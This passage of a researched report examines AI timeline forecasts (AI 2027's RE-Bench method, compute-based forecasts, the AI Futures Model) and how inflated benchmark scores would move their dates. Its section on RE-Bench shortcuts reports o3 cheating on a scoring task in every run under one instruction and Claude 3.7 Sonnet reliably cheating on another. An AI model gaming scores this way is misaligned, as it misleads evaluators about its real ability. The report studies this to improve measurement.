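| Cost and speed | 30 agents for every human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown others | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The gap for longer tasks is the only one the simulation calculates from other inputs, which are a starting horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time. Lifland guessed that an AI saturating RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of between half an hour and 15 hours, and that the required horizon was between 8 and 1,000 hours. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, 2.7 and 89 hours, are five doublings apart. He expected each doubling to take about 3 months, so five would take about 15 months, close to his simulated median of 18. His 80% interval for this gap alone ran from 2 to 144 months.

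For the other gaps, the forecasters entered a range of months directly. They had data on falling prices for the cost and speed gap, but estimated the rest much less rigorously. For larger code bases, Lifland judged the increase in difficulty equivalent to two doublings of the time horizon, or six months, then halved that because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder. For weaker feedback, he estimated how much progress it would take to make up for losing best-of-K. He scaled that up because RE-Bench without best-of-K still gives a lot of feedback, and down because an AI that could manage huge projects would already have learned much of the skill. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months.

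The simulation draws a size for each gap and adds up the sizes. The sizes are correlated, so a run with one large gap tends to have others. The simulation then shortens the total because AI speeds up research, as in the first method. Lifland and Jurkovic expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster at saturation than in 2024, and the speed-up to reach their first-method values (8.5x and 5.5x) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. By the same hand calculation as before, the speed-up reduces the wait to 51% of its length with Lifland's values and 58% with Jurkovic's. Finally, the simulation subtracts the 1.2-month lead of unreleased models over public ones.

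| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median saturation date | October 2026 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| Gaps after the speed-up | 21.7 months | 19.0 months | 38.1 months |
| Date by hand | July 2028 | June 2027 | November 2029 |
| Published median | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

The FutureSearch column uses Lifland's speed-up. The published dates for Lifland and FutureSearch are later than the hand-calculated ones partly because the distributions have long upper tails, which makes the median of the total larger than the sum of the medians. The simulation also includes the slowdown Lifland expects in the late 2020s, and more of FutureSearch's work falls in those slower years because its gaps are larger.

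### FutureSearch's case for larger gaps

FutureSearch's forecasters were more optimistic than Lifland about longer tasks but added 12 months for weaker feedback, 8 for larger code bases, 7 for cost and speed, and 9 for other, unidentified gaps.

FutureSearch's argument about feedback draws on how AIs got their RE-Bench scores. The AIs ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for the human experts, and much of their performance came from adjusting the starting settings until the score went up. That approach fails when nothing returns a score. Real projects also involve dozens of people with changing priorities, and the AI would have to work out what they want. If FutureSearch is right, even an uninflated score of 1.5 would overstate how close an AI is to doing the job, because repeated tuning against a score helps on RE-Bench but not on real projects.

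They objected that Lifland's estimate for larger code bases relied on few data points, and that an AI might need to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes. If companies had to create artificial training data at that scale, doing so could be very hard.

Lifland later found a mistake in his estimate for cost and speed. Done properly, his method would have given about 8 months using RE-Bench data or about 23 months using Epoch AI's data on falling prices, instead of 6.9 months. With his speed-up, the correction would make his forecast for the superhuman coder one to eight months later.

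### Shortcuts on RE-Bench

Two months after AI 2027 came out, METR reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, above all by OpenAI's o3. A software engineer then tested o3 on Optimize LLM Foundry for a one-week course project, described in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*. The model cheated in all ten runs, and in three of ten under a different instruction. Lifland and Jurkovic had kept this task among their five, so dropping Restricted MLM Architecture had not removed the problem.

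Ten runs of one task can't show how often o3 cheated across the whole benchmark. But the drop from ten runs to three shows that prompt wording can greatly change the cheating rate, so a rate measured under one set of instructions is a poor guide to scores under another.

Cheating may have lowered o3's score, if reviewers counted those runs as failures. A LessWrong question, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, asked how o3 had such a long time horizon despite doing worse than other models on RE-Bench. One commenter advised against reading much into the difference, because the RE-Bench result rested on five tasks and the horizon on almost 200. Both explanations could be true, since a few failed runs affect a score far more with five tasks than with 200.

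Best-of-K makes undetected cheating much more damaging. If a model cheats in one run out of ten and the false score beats its honest ones, the best score from 16 attempts has an 81% chance of being false. If it cheats in three runs out of ten, the chance is 99.7%. Detected cheating does much less harm, because removing 30% of the 16 attempts still leaves about 11 to choose from.

RE-Bench also has a contamination risk that METR's private tasks don't. According to BlueDot, which ran the course, the engineer tested o3 on a copy of the tasks from METR's public repository. Any company could train on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. METR's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, found no sign of this. A model trained on the tasks might also learn which kinds of changes raise the score without remembering any particular solution, which would be harder to detect.

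### Scores in 2026

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The company uses the benchmark to check whether its models could automate AI research, and it judged that 1.27 was below its alert threshold.

Google's 1.27 is not directly comparable with AI 2027's 1.5 because the two versions of RE-Bench share only three tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company leaves out two tasks that need internet access, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic left out a different two. Google's version includes Restricted MLM Architecture, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Each model gets 16 two-hour attempts per task, and its score is usually that of the best attempt.

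Gemini 3.1 Pro's best-known result came on Optimize LLM Foundry, where it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human solution. o3 cheated on this task in every run under the original instruction. That doesn't show that Gemini cheated, but a sceptic should read Gemini's runs on this task first. For the previous model, Google DeepMind described checking for spurious failures, bugs in the test environment and deliberate underperformance, which would not necessarily have caught a shortcut.

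Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists how often each model passed the tasks in METR's time-horizon runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of the time, o3 19%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. A pass requires only the average score humans reach in eight hours, which is far below the 1.5 that AI 2027 counts as saturation, so Opus 4.6 hasn't necessarily saturated RE-Bench in that sense. But its pass rate has almost no room left to rise, so pass-or-fail scoring can no longer distinguish between stronger models.

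Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of the time in METR's runs, yet it scored above the human solution in Google's tests. The task selection and set-up differ, but much of the gap could come from Google taking the best of 16 attempts. If a model has a 35% chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of 16 will almost certainly pass.

Newer benchmarks guard against shortcuts more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, has an AI auditor check every submission. Its researchers confirm flagged cases by hand before discarding them, and a run whose submissions are all discarded scores no better than a naive baseline. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting, which the researchers credit partly to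 their prompt and task design. The auditor is itself based on Opus 5.5 and may miss tricks that the same model invents. Still, the result is a reason not to apply o3's cheating rate to the models of late 2026.

### How far a discount moves the date

On a logistic curve, the ratio of the score to the room left above it, score ÷ (ceiling − score), grows exponentially. It was 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 0.43, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at saturation it is 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or 3. That is a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings. If saturation comes in mid-2026, 16 months later, the ratio doubles every 5.7 months. The delay that a discount causes is then

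delay = 5.7 × log₂(ratio before the discount ÷ ratio after it)

This curve predicts a score of 1.30 for February 2026, and Google reported 1.27. The match is encouraging, but it is partly luck because the tasks were different.

The share of runs with cheating doesn't convert exactly into a score discount, because best-of-K can make the effect on the score much smaller or much larger than that share. The table uses a 30% cut, because o3 cheated in 30% of runs under the changed instruction, along with the usual 2x and 4x discounts. The last column applies the same discounts to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

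| Discount | Delay from a score of 0.6 | Delay from a score of 1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% cut | 3.9 months | 6.4 months |
| 2x | 7.3 months | 10.8 months |
| 4x | 13.7 months | 18.3 months |

Discounting the later score causes a longer delay because scores rise slowly near the ceiling. The calculation holds the ceiling at 2.0, which is an assumption about the tasks rather than a measured score. It also holds the steepness of the curve fixed, so the delays would be longer if only the newest scores were inflated.

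All of this delay carries over to the final date, because the method adds the gaps to the saturation date. A 30% cut to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would move Lifland's hand-calculated date from July to November 2028. The delay would be slightly longer in the full simulation, where more of the work would fall in the slower years. A 4x discount would delay the date by 13.7 months. In the first method, the same discount on the time horizon added only 4.7 months to Lifland's constant-growth date.

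Inflated time horizons matter much less in this method. If the AI that saturates RE-Bench had a quarter of the horizon Lifland expected, the gap for longer tasks would grow by two doublings, or 6 months at the 2024 pace. The speed-up reduces this to about 3 months.

The choice of forecaster moves the date much further. FutureSearch's median is 2032 and Lifland's is December 2028. Both used the same saturation interval, so the difference comes mainly from the gaps. For the RE-Bench score alone to delay Lifland's median by three years, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have to have scored about 0.01 instead of 0.6. Lifland's May 2025 revision delayed this method's median by 15 months, to March 2030, more than a 4x discount to the score would.

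### titotal's objection and the reply

These delays assume that the fitted curve determines the saturation date, so that a lower score would push it back. titotal pointed out that Lifland and Jurkovic set the saturation dates by judgement and did not use the logistic fit in the forecast. Discounting the scores therefore moves the date only if the forecaster decides to move it.

Overriding the fit was defensible, since the curve rested on a short record of scores and an assumed ceiling, and the forecasters had more recent information. But it makes the forecast hard to check. If METR had announced in May 2025 that a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was false, the method would not have determined how far to move Lifland's date. His interval for saturation was more than five years wide, so he could have left it unchanged.

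titotal also argued that the saturation dates conflict with the time-horizon trend. The forecasters' published values show the tension. Jurkovic expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. From 15 minutes in March 2025, his 4.5-month doubling time gives about one hour by December 2025, his median date for saturation, and doesn't reach 2.4 hours until around June 2026. Lifland's values disagree in the other direction, with the horizon arriving about three months before saturation. Errors of this size are small compared with the gaps, but they show that the two halves of the method were not fitted together.

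The AI Futures Project replied that it might plausibly have left RE-Bench out. The forecast would then start from the measured time horizon and add the remaining gaps directly. With Lifland's numbers, the horizon would need 8.5 doublings to go from 15 minutes to 89 hours, which would take 38 months at the 2024 pace. The other six gaps would add 24.5 months. Given the speed-up and the 1.2-month lead of unreleased models, the superhuman coder would arrive in November 2027, eight months earlier than with RE-Bench included. A 4x discount on the horizon would delay that date by 4.7 months, the same as in the first method.

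## Compute-based forecasts and the benchmark scores inside them

Both of AI 2027's methods start from a benchmark result. Compute-based forecasts are instead based on estimates of how much computing it would take to train an AI with the required abilities and when a company could afford that much. Benchmarks still affect the date, but less visibly, through the estimated rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing needed.

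### A requirement without test scores

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. She used the human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. One of Cotra's anchors is the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Another is all the computing that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Other anchors combine the size of the brain with what researchers know about training artificial neural networks.

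Cotra weighted each anchor and combined the anchors with forecasts of cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Her original median forecast was around 2050, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model starts from a similar compute requirement and adds an economic model. Davidson used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so the later stages pass faster than the earlier ones.

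Contamination and shortcuts can't inflate these compute requirements, because no test score goes into them. The requirements are still very uncertain. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, a gap that would take 11.5 years to cross even at 30x growth a year. The choice of anchor can therefore move the date further than any correction for inflated scores discussed below. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now put their central estimates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to stress-test these models, which increasingly shape expectations and investment.

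### Where the scores come in

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If new algorithms let a company reach the same ability with a third of the compute, its effective compute triples without any new chips. To estimate that gain, researchers have to judge whether two models have the same ability, and they usually do this with a benchmark score.

If newer models' scores are more inflated than older models', a newer model needs less compute to match an older model's score than to match the older model's ability. Algorithmic progress then looks faster than it is, and the forecast date comes out too early.

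Measured algorithmic progress also depends on which score researchers hold fixed. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, which is equivalent to effective compute doubling every 16 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why such figures are sensitive to the chosen threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold just by using more compute, so algorithms seem to contribute little, whereas they seem to contribute almost everything when the threshold is hard.

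Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, another compute-based forecast, also takes its baseline rate of progress from image recognition. The baseline is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x, with an 80% interval of 1.8x to 6x. The model then adjusts this rate for the chance that progress towards transformative AI runs at a different speed.

Cotra and Davidson had already allowed for inflated scores. According to Epoch AI, Cotra lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress partly because developers optimise their models for benchmarks, and Davidson made a similar argument. Her adjustment may have been too large, since the blogger Scott Alexander argued that she had underestimated algorithmic progress, which may have put her forecast date more than a decade too late.

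### Estimates from 2x to 60x a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). This means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year (1.8 to 5.3).

The study measured performance by how well a model predicts text in two standard collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. A model can't take a shortcut on this test as it can on a coding task. Contamination is possible, because Wikitext comes from Wikipedia, which companies commonly use for training. The statistical assumptions are a bigger weakness. The method treats every company's algorithms as equally good at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that true growth might therefore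 be as much as 9x slower than estimated. The study also covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to 3x, one of about 4x from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one of about 3x based on prices. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based one tracks the cost of using models, not of training them.

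A year later, Epoch AI estimated the rate from the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k uses three generations of Meta's Llama models because models within a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual saving in compute was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x.

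Only twelve Llama models determine k, and the result depends heavily on which generation is used. Llama 2 alone gives 4x and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x.

The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with record low compute. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by 16x a year on the median line and by nearly 60x on a weighted average. The overall best guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to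 200x.

Estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. A LessWrong commenter on the full post attributed the high average to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that had used unusually large amounts of compute. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44x and the median stayed at 16x.

A more serious problem for forecasting is that MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can cheaply reproduce an ability that some model already has. Later developers can train on the leading model's outputs, which doesn't help anyone reach a new ability first. The same commenter also raised inflation as a concern, noting that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and that benchmarks become more contaminated over time, though perhaps not by much. The author accepted these as important limitations.

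*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) doesn't rely on the scores of finished models. It compares small models trained with older and newer designs by their errors in predicting text. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3x less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI reports that extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a rate of algorithmic progress of about 2.2x a year. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning.

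| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Exposure to inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Text prediction in the researchers' own training runs | 2.2x | Low |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | Low |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | ECI | 6x (1x to 50x) | High |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 16x to 60x | High |

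The estimates most exposed to inflation are also the highest, but inflation may not be the reason, because they also cover more recent models and include some of the gains from post-training, which the lower estimates leave out. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an overall rate of about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author thinks optimising for benchmarks justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

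### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The 6x estimate can only be as good as the ECI. Epoch AI adapted the index from a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models tested on several benchmarks to put the benchmarks on one scale. On that scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models, all with results on at least four benchmarks.

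The formula shows how much one inflated score can raise a model's ECI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. If contamination raised that score to 85%, the benchmark alone would imply an ECI of 153.7. Epoch AI's rule is that 5 points roughly match a doubling of the time horizon, so the extra 3.7 points are about three-quarters of a doubling. If the model also had nine uncontaminated scores of equal weight, its ECI would rise by only about 0.4 points. With three, it would rise by 0.9.

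If a fault such as a leak raises every model's score equally, the fit mostly lowers its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty rather than raising its estimates of the models' capabilities. Inflation is harmful when it grows from one generation of models to the next across many benchmarks, because averaging doesn't remove it. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, so the index may overestimate some models. The index also uses each model's highest score across settings, which makes a lucky or false result more likely to be included.

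Time horizons can't serve as an independent check on the ECI, because METR's results are among its 59 benchmarks. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ECI explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They also tried predicting horizons from single benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 and stopped using it, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Staff examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%), had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found contamination, since every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair for some tasks.

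The faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. If a model that hadn't memorized the repairs failed all 82 faulty tasks, it could score at most 84%. The best published result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and 80.9% of all the tasks is equivalent to 97% of the sound ones. Near this limit, real improvement barely raises the score, but a model can still gain by recalling the original repairs, which pass even the faulty tests.

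Epoch AI once judged the error rate of SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch AI still includes it in the ECI. Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate, such as the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems of which 40% or more had errors. Its descriptions of the index give no figure for how much the flaws in SWE-bench Verified change the index. The effect on a model with many other scores is probably a fraction of a point, as in the example above.

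Many evaluators have moved to SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as better but still imperfect. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. The wider range makes the test harder, but developers can still train on the public tasks. SWE-bench Pro isn't in the ECI, so its faults don't affect the 6x estimate.

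### How far the date moves

With a constant rate of progress, the wait in a compute-based forecast is

years = orders of magnitude to go ÷ (log₁₀ of yearly growth in training compute + log₁₀ of yearly algorithmic progress)

Suppose the milestone needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and better chips and more spending increase training compute by 5x a year. If algorithmic progress adds 6x a year, the two together add 0.70 + 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait is 4.1 years. The wait is 5.1 years if algorithmic progress is 3x a year, and 6.0 years if it is 2x. Slowing algorithmic progress from 6x to 2x therefore delays the date by less than two years, because hardware and spending keep growing. MIRI's rates of 16x and 60x would shorten the wait to 3.2 and 2.4 years, if catch-up rates applied to new abilities.

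Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, about 38% of the yearly rise in b would have to be false for the true rate to be 3x instead of 6x, and 61% for it to be 2x. When converted into time horizons with the same paper's formula, these shares correspond to inflation growing by about 1.5x a year in the first case and nearly 2x a year in the second.

The delay is longer if the forecaster states the requirement in terms of older algorithms, as Cotra and Davidson both did. Past algorithmic progress then counts towards meeting the requirement, so if that progress was overestimated, the milestone is also further away than it looked. The last column of the table assumes that the forecaster had credited six years of past progress at 6x a year and now corrects the estimates of both past and future progress.

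| Algorithmic progress per year | Correcting the future rate only | Correcting the past as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 3x | 5.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 2x | 6.0 years | 8.9 years |

In models with feedback, such as Davidson's, inflated estimates of progress can change whether the model predicts continued acceleration, as well as the dates it predicts. These models depend on the returns to software research, which Epoch AI defines as the number of times compute efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If returns are above 1, AI that improves its own software can keep accelerating without more hardware, but if they are below 1, the acceleration fades. Existing estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. If a forecaster estimated returns of 1.2 from progress of 6x a year and the true rate was 3x, the corrected value would be about 0.7.

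Epoch AI's newsletter gives a separate reason to lower the estimate. Some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, so part of the measured progress comes from companies using more compute rather than from research. Measured progress would therefore slow if compute stopped growing, even if no benchmark scores were inflated.

### Seven systems with both measurements

Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Model, convert effective compute into a time horizon. With the figures from Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, ten times more effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 4, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 across the three Llama generations. At the central factor, raising the horizon from 16 hours to 2,000 would take 3.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or 27 months if effective compute grows 30x a year. The range across the Llama generations is 23 to 39 months. The central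 figure is close to the 27.9 months that a 4-month doubling time gives, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on METR's horizons.

Very little data exists for checking this kind of conversion. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. None of the 35 systems with released weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every 2026 release in the sample.

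A forecaster therefore has to fit the relationship on older models and apply it to the newest ones. If cheating or contamination has increased since then, the fit won't reveal it, because it leaves out the models most likely to be affected. The forecaster also can't tell from the seven systems whether a longer horizon came from more compute, better algorithms, better data or a different test set-up, since all of these changed together.

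Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme, so an error in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all 52 at once. Costa finds that too few other groups run overlapping measurements over long periods, but doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made the audit possible. The record is Costa's own selection of releases, not a full list, so the percentages don't describe the whole field.

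Costa also compared seven systems tested on both of METR's suites and found that a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. This is consistent with METR's finding that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when it changed suites, since 165 divided by 1.2 is about 137. Seven systems are too few for a precise conversion. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in growth between the suites would take about 31 systems.

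Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion using horizons from the old suite. If Costa's ratio holds, the same growth in effective compute produces more horizon doublings on the new suite, and the time to reach 2,000 hours falls from 27 months to about 23. Changing the suite would then move the date by about as much as halving the starting horizon.

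## The AI Futures Model and its three ways to date automated coding

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of AI 2027's methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Like the compute-based forecasts, it projects effective compute, but it used METR's time horizon to estimate how much of it automating coding would take. Since August 2026, the forecasters have also estimated this amount from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, and from AI companies' revenue.

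### What drives progress in the model

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. An AC doesn't have to be as efficient as AI 2027's superhuman coder. One reader objected that no company will ever face this choice, so it's hard to tell when the milestone has been reached. The AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but thought the alternatives it had considered were worse.

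After the AC, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. An AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers.

Effective compute determines both abilities. As it grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Tasks that AI still can't do hold back the rest because, in the model, work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much coding labour makes coding only about ten times as fast.

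Coding speed and the computing power available for experiments together determine how many experiments a company can run. Multiplying that by research taste gives research effort, which improves the algorithms:

yearly gain in software efficiency = research effort × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, the part of effective compute that comes from better algorithms. β sets how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves coding and research taste, and the loop repeats.

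This feedback is much weaker than in AI 2027. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new model gave December 2031. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of those five years are due to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and including the computing power that experiments need added another. Updated estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time horizon, added only about one year.

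Inflated scores could also affect the stages after the AC. The forecasters estimated how fast research taste improves based on how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on various tests. If some of those scores were inflated, the AIs took longer to pass through the range than it seemed, and the SAR should arrive later. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers.

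### From a time horizon to an amount of compute

The original model used the time horizon only to set the effective compute that an AC would need. It compared METR's trend in 80% horizons with the estimated growth in effective compute over the same period to find how much growth each doubling of the horizon required. It then extended that relationship to the horizon length the forecaster thought an AC would need.

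The effective compute at that point became the requirement, and the model assumed that AI could do all coding tasks once effective compute reached that level. A separate estimate of today's coding uplift set the other end of the automation curve. The forecast date was when simulated effective compute met the requirement.

Until August 2026, the conversion assumed that human researchers alone had produced the recent progress. The AI Futures Project dropped that assumption because AI had begun to speed up research noticeably. The old assumption understated the growth in effective compute, and therefore how much of it each doubling of the horizon required, so the forecast dates were too early.

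Discounting the time horizon therefore changes only the requirement. Today's uplift is a separate input, so a lower starting horizon doesn't reduce the help that AI already gives researchers. If the forecaster keeps the present doubling time the same, dividing the starting horizon by 4 has the same effect as multiplying the required horizon by 4, unlike in the earlier examples with feedback.

### How much easier each doubling gets

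The most influential input is a factor for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At 0.9, each doubling needs 10% less growth in effective compute (measured in orders of magnitude) than the one before. At 1, every doubling needs the same growth, and above 1, each needs more than the one before.

Lifland requires an 80% time horizon of 125 work-years for an automated coder (AC). Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes, so 17.7 doublings remain. The table converts these into doublings of today's size, using the earlier formula for shortening doublings.

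| Factor | Today-sized doublings to 125 work-years | Added by a 4x discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 16.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 | 17.7 | 2.0 |

Moving the factor from 0.9 to 1 more than doubles the remaining orders of magnitude of effective compute. It also makes the effect of a 4x discount about seven times as large. The date moves even more than one would expect from the table, because computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years of the model's forecast.

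One user of the model's website set the factor to 1 and got an AC in 2042. That result is plausible, since one of the model's developers got January 2040 by raising the factor to 0.99 and leaving the website's other inputs at their defaults. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, found that constant doublings moved his own AC date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used a doubling time of about 4 months to match the recent trend. A constant trend therefore gives anything from 2030 to the 2040s, depending mostly on the doubling time and the required horizon.

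Kokotajlo prefers a factor below 1 because, as Lifland argued in defence of AI 2027, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. A commenter on the model replied that this argument concerns only the relationship between effective compute and METR's measure. If a company needs a certain amount of effective compute before AI can replace its engineers, superexponential horizon growth would mean longer horizons when the company reaches that amount, but the company wouldn't reach it any sooner.

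The forecasters answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an AC, so it makes sense to base the requirement on the horizon. Both points have some merit. The dispute is about whether a given horizon, for example one work-year, means the same thing on both curves. If it does, superexponential growth makes the AC arrive earlier. If the same horizon is a less demanding achievement on a superexponential curve, the forecaster should also raise the required horizon, which would cancel part of that speedup.

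### The April 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

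Part of that cut came from the change of suite, which reduced METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. Lifland's cut was 18% and Kokotajlo's was 27%. The new suite may well be the better measure, but the revision doesn't show that progress had sped up by that much since December.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he requires for an AC from three work-years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time, the formula for a discount gives the effect of that cut:

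4 × log₂(3) = 6.3 months earlier

Multiplying the starting horizon by 3 would have had the same effect. A forecaster who cut the requirement to one year and then applied a 3x discount to the latest score would be back at the original date. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a 3x discount means about 24% of its successes on four-hour tasks were false. Using only METR's private tasks and correcting for noise in the task times shortened that model's horizon by a factor of about 2.2.

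So a single judgement about the threshold moved the date further than most plausible corrections to METR's measurement would. Opus 4.6 affected the forecast twice, since its long horizon raised the trend and its performance lowered the threshold. That isn't necessarily double counting, because Kokotajlo may have been reacting to the model's usefulness in practice. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. But if Kokotajlo was reacting to benchmark results, inflation in those results would have moved the date twice.

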